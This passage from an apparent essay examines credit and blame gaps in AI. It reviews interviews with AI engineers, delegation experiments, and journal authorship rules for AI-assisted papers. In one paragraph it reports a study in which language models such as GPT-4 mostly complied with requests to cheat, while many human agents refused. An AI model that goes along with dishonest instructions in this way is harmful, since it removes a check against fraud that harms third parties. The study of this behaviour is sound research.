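Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They found that engineers readily acknowledged possible harms but usually thought somebody else should deal with them. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built machine translation demonstrations, knew the translations might be biased but expected the next engineer to handle the bias. He thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible.

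Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that engineers working on one part can ignore how the others work. This is a sensible way to write code, but it can also teach people to ignore what happens outside their own part. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each party can plausibly redirect the blame.

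The same interviews are some of the best available evidence on what does make designers careful. Several engineers worried about their own or their company's reputation. One said that because public opinion affected profits, his employer had cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using his team's software unethically. Another found it hard when people outside work asked whether his software helped drones kill. This suggests that the prospect of blame motivates engineers even when they don't believe they could have prevented the harm.

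Credit seems to motivate care less well, because people often give it for something else. A university researcher told Widder and Nafus that conference audiences didn't ask what ethical steps he had taken and "just want to see your result". In companies, engineers preferred work that led to features for customers, and managers often had contractors write model cards, which document what an AI model is for and where it fails. In the model, credit encourages care because care leads directly to success. If people instead praise whatever looks impressive at launch, more credit could encourage engineers to add features when they should be testing.

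Some engineers acted on conscience alone. A client asked one team to track factory workers with computer vision, and an engineer watched the client's videos of people sewing from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept it at low priority until the client left. They could expect no public credit, and their employer might well have blamed them for losing a customer.

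These studies are small, and they record what people say about their work rather than how carefully they do it. The interviewers asked mainly about harm, not about whether engineers felt overlooked when their systems succeeded. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed also tended to work at some distance from end users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build and run their own models, have fewer outsiders to pass responsibility to, though one team can still pass it to another.

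### Delegating to machines

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that its rival Lufthansa had become much more expensive on German routes. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way.

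The experiment involved 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or on an agent's. The agent was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other, and the algorithm made mistakes as often as the people in the room. One answer, picked at random, decided whether a third person got a bonus. That person could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4, and stated in advance what they would do in each case. The average changes in pay were as follows.

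| Group | Whose answer counted | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent | Chooser's own | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| Human agent | Another participant's | +20.94 | +8.26 |
| Algorithm | Chooser's own | +23.78 | +8.53 |
| Algorithm | The algorithm's | +27.00 | +12.96 |

Choosers who relied on the algorithm lost no credit when it succeeded, and people treated them more leniently when it failed. That is nearly the reverse of what Nyholm recommends. The leniency may be fair, though, because choosers had seen how often the algorithm made mistakes, and it wasn't careless for someone who doubted their own answers to rely on it.

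The result is also fragile. The difference after failure was only just significant (*p* = 0.041), and the lack of a significant difference in the group with a human agent doesn't prove that people treat the two kinds of delegation differently. Even after failures, people gave choosers extra money on average, so "escaping punishment" mostly meant receiving more extra money.

Participants did not take much advantage of this leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, but the difference was not significant. Those who expected to have made more errors were more likely to delegate. Feier and colleagues warn that people who notice the pattern may behave worse. Managers have more reason to notice it than the students in the study, because their careers are at stake rather than a few euros.

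Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held a human more responsible when her teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Their result may differ from the German experiment's because nobody in their stories knew which team member had made the mistake. In the German experiment, people did not know what the chooser had done, but they set a reward or cut for each possible case, so they could treat the algorithm's errors differently from the chooser's own. If that is the explanation, a company can more easily avoid blame by using an algorithm when it can show that the algorithm made the error.

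Delegation can affect people's honesty as well as how others judge them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each report paid one to six US cents, depending on the number, so people could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others gave the job to a machine by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

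About 95% of participants who reported die rolls themselves were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, the figure was about 75% when they gave it rules, 50% when they gave it training examples and 15% when they set a dial towards profit or accuracy. The first two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the machine to work out how, without spelling out the lie as they would in a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".

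More than 15% of people probably meant to be honest. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so anyone who set it carelessly would usually have looked dishonest.

The participants were delegators rather than designers, but designers also choose training data and set goals. A practitioner whom Orr and Davis interviewed described executives who tell their data scientists to maximise profit without understanding the models. Such an executive is in much the same position as a participant turning the dial. If the finding carries over to companies, requiring managers to write down what a system must not do may make their systems more honest.

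In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans to. When they asked for full cheating, language models such as GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. Replacing a colleague with a machine may therefore remove an important check on a designer who wants to cheat, because a colleague can object. Prohibitions written for the specific task made the models comply with cheating requests less often but usually did not stop them altogether.

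*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that, in a game where members of a group must each give something up to avoid a shared loss, people behaved better when they delegated. Whether delegation makes people behave better or worse probably depends on what the machine lets them hide and from whom.

### The missing evidence on designers

No study seems to have varied how much credit or blame AI designers expect and then measured how carefully they work. The delegation experiments show how people behave when they act through a machine, but the participants hadn't built the machine and had no professional reputation at stake. The interviews are with designers, but they can't separate the effect of reputation from the effects of pay, deadlines or conscience.

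It is unknown whether designers who get little credit become less careful, leave the field, or carry on as before because their pay makes up for it. Resignations from AI companies wouldn't settle the question, because an engineer who leaves may want recognition, have a better offer, or object to what the company is building. A direct test would compare teams doing similar work, only some of which expect outsiders to learn their names, and count the faults each team leaves in its system.

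## Can missing credit be supplied the way missing blame can?

Companies and journals could try to make up for missing credit, for example by naming more of the people behind a result. Nyholm claims that positive responsibility gaps (missing credit) are harder to fill than negative ones (missing blame), which suggests that such efforts will often fail. To test this claim, we first need to look at how people could fill a negative gap.

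### Accepting blame in advance

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed supplying the missing blame for Sparrow's killer robots by having a senior officer or politician accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, even if nothing else connects this person with a particular attack. They call this a "blank check" and would make it a condition of holding the post. They compare it with medical consent, in which a patient accepts the risks of an operation, and with starting a job, which brings new duties.

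The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that nobody can become blameworthy this way. Suppose a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still kills soldiers who are surrendering. She has done nothing wrong, and her earlier declaration doesn't change that. If she was careless, she is to blame with or without the declaration. Kiener adds that declaring yourself worthy of hatred doesn't make it fitting for others to hate you.

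The commander might accept punishment without blame, as in strict liability. But the criminal law mostly reserves strict liability for minor offences that carry little stigma, and she would be answering for something like a war crime. When she took the post, she also couldn't foresee what she might be punished for. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer, but then she could refuse when it mattered most, and the gap would stay open.

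Champagne and Tonkens mention in passing that the officer would accept praise as well as blame. The same objection applies, because volunteering does not make her deserve either. If the weapon spares a village through no skill or care of hers, she deserves no praise, even if she volunteered for it. If she did show skill or care, she deserves praise whether or not she volunteered.

Nyholm's claim depends instead on the duty to supervise, which people deserve blame for neglecting. But if a supervisor is careful and the machine does harm anyway, the gap in blame remains. An organisation can also give someone a task that takes skill, and she will deserve credit if she does it well. In both cases the organisation creates an opportunity to deserve blame or credit, and whether she deserves it depends on how she does the job.

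A hospital can create a duty to check scans with a one-page memo, but to keep a task that takes skill, it may have to leave people some work that a machine would do faster. This is a good practical reason to expect positive gaps to be harder to fill.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Volunteering can't create blame, but Kiener thinks it can create answerability. A person who declares that she will answer for a harm thereby owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent a repetition. He compares this with promising, which gives the recipient some control because she can insist on the promise or waive it. A patient harmed by an AI system may likewise want the hospital to owe her an explanation, not just offer one as a favour. Kiener restricts this power to people who helped develop or use the system, because an apology from a stranger would mean little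 and might even be insulting.

Sometimes nobody will volunteer to answer to a victim, so Kiener would let organisations make answerability a condition of certain jobs. This is less harsh than a blank cheque because the person who answers can still show that she was not at fault.

He later concluded that much of this answerability exists without anyone volunteering. In *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024), he argues that a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

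1. She caused the harm.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, because it doesn't require fault. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken all due care runs over a child. He isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account, even if he can say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Evidence that he took care, which wouldn't protect him under strict liability, does protect him from blame here, but he still has to answer to the parents.

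Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, but didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. In the same way, when the driver's precautions fail, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Many philosophers who write about answerability disagree, because they think people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and this accident doesn't reflect the driver's. But they still have to explain why it would be wrong for the driver to shrug off the accident.

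When a self-driving car kills someone, the engineers, testers, interface designers and user may all meet Kiener's two conditions. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap, and that this abundance is hard to manage in practice. The patient whose tumour was too faint for anyone to see could demand an account from the company, the hospital and the radiologist, even if none of them was to blame. Volunteering is still useful here because one person can take on the job of answering her.

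### Why credit has no equivalent

Meeting Kiener's conditions isn't enough to earn credit for a good outcome. The radiologist helped find the faint tumour, and looking for tumours was her duty. But if she ordered the biopsy only because the hospital's rules required it, explaining this might satisfy the patient without earning her any credit.

Gardner's idea doesn't help either. A parent who takes the children to the beach has done what there was reason to do and has nothing to make up for. Harm can create an obligation even when nobody was at fault, but success doesn't create a similar obligation that someone could meet by claiming credit.

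Someone who answers for a harm accepts a burden for the victim's sake, which can do some good even if she was not at fault. But claiming an achievement that isn't hers mainly helps herself, and may take credit from the person who did the work. Kiener argues for volunteering to take responsibility only in cases of harm, and doubts that his argument would extend to good outcomes.

The nearest equivalent for credit is accepting thanks on behalf of others. A grateful patient may want someone to thank, and the head of radiology can accept her letter for the department. This is good for the patient, but accepting the letter doesn't mean the head of radiology earned the credit.

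A modified version of Nyholm's claim therefore holds. Someone can still give a victim an explanation and an apology when nobody is to blame for the harm, but there is no comparable way to help a worker who wanted to achieve something when nobody deserves credit for the success.

### What journals require of authors

If somebody has earned credit but other people don't know about it, a better record can help. Scientific journals have detailed rules for this, because being an author brings both credit and accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose criteria are widely accepted in medicine, sets out four requirements in *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*:

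- **Contribution:** a substantial part in designing the work, or in acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
- **Writing:** drafting the text or reviewing its intellectual content critically.
- **Approval:** approving the final version.
- **Accountability:** agreeing to make sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved.

An author must meet all four authorship criteria. Anyone can agree to be accountable for a work, but that can't substitute for contributing to it. People who only raised the money or helped with the writing belong in the acknowledgements.

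ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, and it holds humans responsible for everything they submit. Authors must also disclose how they used AI, and ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that hiding this use may count as misconduct. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January.

Suppose someone submits a paper that a language model wrote from one vague prompt. She has made no substantial contribution, so she doesn't qualify as an author, yet she is responsible for every error in the paper. In this case the rules produce the asymmetry that Nyholm describes.

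Disclosure can restore credit if it shows how much a person did. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that authors submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix, and did so with their own comment. The same record would justify giving less credit to a user who did little. Disclosure may also make careful users seem less credible. *Opinion paper: generative AI and the future of scientometrics* describes a survey of people with university degrees, who thought that using AI made a writer less credible. They thought help from another person did too, but that the human helper deserved more credit than the AI.

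Such attitudes give authors a reason not to disclose their use of AI. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and colleagues, 2025) opposes compulsory disclosure for help with writing. Voluntary disclosure would protect careful users from prejudice but make it harder for readers to tell them from careless ones.

A bare statement that the author used AI is not much help either. Journal editors who took part in *Algorithmic scholarship and academic evaluation* (2026) mostly agreed that human authors must remain accountable, but struggled to say where assistance becomes delegation. One said that correcting grammar felt very different from drafting an argument.

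Stating what the person did is more useful. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) points out that a contribution can be too small to make someone a work's sole creator but large enough to make her its editor. Someone who chose and corrected a generated text can get all the credit she deserves by calling herself its editor.

Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, would separate accountability from credit altogether. He has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and says some authors now send in two or three full-length manuscripts a week. He argues that editors can't reliably tell who wrote a text, and that a named guarantor should instead vouch for each paper and face professional consequences if its claims or sources turn out false. He would leave funders and hiring committees to investigate who deserves credit.

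A guarantor's signature is enough for accountability, but Schuklenk's proposal leaves the problem of credit unsolved, because a hiring committee that sees only the published paper can't find out who did the work any more easily than an editor can.

### The senior-author argument

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can be authors of papers that a language model drafted for them. Three of its four authors, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, also worked on the 2023 comment, so readers may wonder whether they have changed their minds.

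They compare two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some references, and asks him to write a paper. She criticises his draft, he revises it, and she checks the argument and citations before adding her name as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with a language model that is also called Charlie, and discloses this. Neither professor writes a word of the text. The argument is short:

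1. Smith is an author.
2. If Smith is an author, so is Jones.
3. So Jones is an author.

Smith meets all four ICMJE criteria, since reviewing a draft critically counts as much as writing one. Jones made the same contribution, so it would be inconsistent to exclude her. Hurshman and colleagues accept that Smith's way of working has other benefits, such as training a young researcher, but deny that these make Smith more of an author. They also accept that in poetry and fiction, where choosing the words is much of the work, someone who uses a model may be harder to count as an author.

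Someone could reject the first step by arguing that senior researchers already get too much credit. Hurshman and colleagues reply that journals would then have to revise their authorship criteria, and many researchers would no longer count as authors. They describe the choice fairly, but they don't show that the present criteria are right.

The argument is compatible with the 2023 comment. Jones supplied the idea and checked the result, which took the effort and talent that credit requires. The student who handed in an exam paper written by ChatGPT did neither. Authorship is also a threshold, while credit comes in degrees. Hurshman and colleagues say that Jones is probably less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone, which fits the claim that relying on AI lowers credit.

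The comparison even gives the asymmetry some support, as becomes clear when the credit and blame for each part of the work are separated.

| | Credit for directing and checking | Credit for drafting | Blame for an invented citation that nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo author | Solo author | Solo author | Solo author |
| Smith | Smith | Her postdoc | Smith and her postdoc |
| Jones | Jones | Nobody | Jones, and perhaps the model's designers |

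Smith and Jones deserve the same credit. But Smith shares the blame for a false citation with her postdoc, while Jones can't share it with the model. Smith's postdoc also receives the credit for drafting that Smith gives up. In Jones's case nobody receives that credit, so a positive gap remains.

Hurshman and colleagues notice a related unfairness. Jones is the only author listed on her paper, while Smith has to share the byline, although both did the same work. They see this as a practical reason to list the model as an author, but don't commit to a policy. Listing it would make Jones's share clearer, but it would conflict with ICMJE's rules and wouldn't make the model accountable the way a postdoc is.

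Copyright law has a similar standard. Moruzzi (2026) argues in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* that the law implicitly requires an author to act intentionally, guide the work and express something through it. People can meet these conditions with AI's help, but some AI-generated works have no author. Jones would have a good case for authorship, unlike someone who typed one vague prompt.

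Recognising Jones as an author also wouldn't restore everything she gave up. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) distinguishes the value of a finished text from the value of producing it, which includes exercising imagination and judgement. Jones would get credit for the paper but would still have had less practice at writing.

### Naming the people behind a system

A better record could be enough to give designers the credit they have earned but don't receive. For example, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) credits a designer in its byline. The paper is about how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured its key formula, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The byline lists four physicists and "Kevin Weil on behalf of OpenAI".

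According to the Morning Star, Weil was listed in the byline on behalf of ChatGPT because the site that hosts the paper doesn't accept AI systems as authors. But the byline names OpenAI, so it credits the company without identifying the engineers who trained either model.

Research teams already have ways to name very large numbers of people. A 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination had more than 15,000 co-authors, as Hurshman and colleagues note. A team can also publish under a group name and list its members elsewhere in the paper, stating which are authors and which are collaborators. Many journals add a statement of what each person contributed, often using a standard set of 14 roles.

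An AI company could do something similar by listing, in its public report on a scan reader, who assembled the training scans, who trained the system, who tested it and who decided that its miss rate was acceptable. Researchers who used the system could then cite the report. This would credit the designers for the system without suggesting that they had found each tumour themselves. Future employers might read the list, even though most patients would not.

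Naming people also makes them easier to blame. A junior engineer might refuse to be named as the tester if she expected her managers to blame her for every failure. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026), by a working group of journal editors and others, suggests a way to limit this risk. The group considers it unrealistic to hold every member of a large team accountable for everything. It proposes that each author should answer for their own contribution, and at least some should take responsibility for ensuring that problems anywhere in the work are investigated. In an AI company, the tester would answer for her tests and a senior manager for the decision to release the system.

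### Are the gaps worth filling?

Tigard's critique of the achievement gap seemed to count against negative gaps too, and in a separate paper he denies that technology creates them. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as covering two cases. If investigators can trace responsibility for a harm to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, there is still no gap, because it is a mistake to demand that anyone be responsible.

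The argument applies equally to credit, so if it succeeds, neither kind of gap that Nyholm compares exists. But Tigard could accept that nobody is to blame for the missed tumour and still think somebody should explain it to the patient. Kiener notes that volunteers would be useful even without gaps, because one person could take over a responsibility spread thinly among many. Someone who took everyone's small shares of credit, though, would deprive them of what they had earned.

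Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps but thinks some are worth having. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which a person can't meet one serious obligation without failing another. A doctor with two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, may have time to save only one. She can tell herself that the choice wasn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to a colleague just moves the burden, but a machine wouldn't feel guilt. Danaher argues that people can benefit from this only if they accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the choice. He also warns that some systems make tragic choices harder.

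His argument doesn't transfer easily to credit, which is seldom a burden. But the doctor's choice could bring her gratitude from one family and resentment from the other, and if she leaves it to a machine, she gives up both. Many doctors would probably accept that, since being thanked for choosing one patient over another could be painful. In such cases, it is reasonable to give up credit to avoid blame. Doing so is harder to justify for an ordinary diagnosis, which involves no tragic choice.

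A lack of credit could also help where people compete too hard for it. If hiring committees gave researchers no credit for papers they barely contributed to, fewer would have a reason to send Schuklenk three manuscripts a week.
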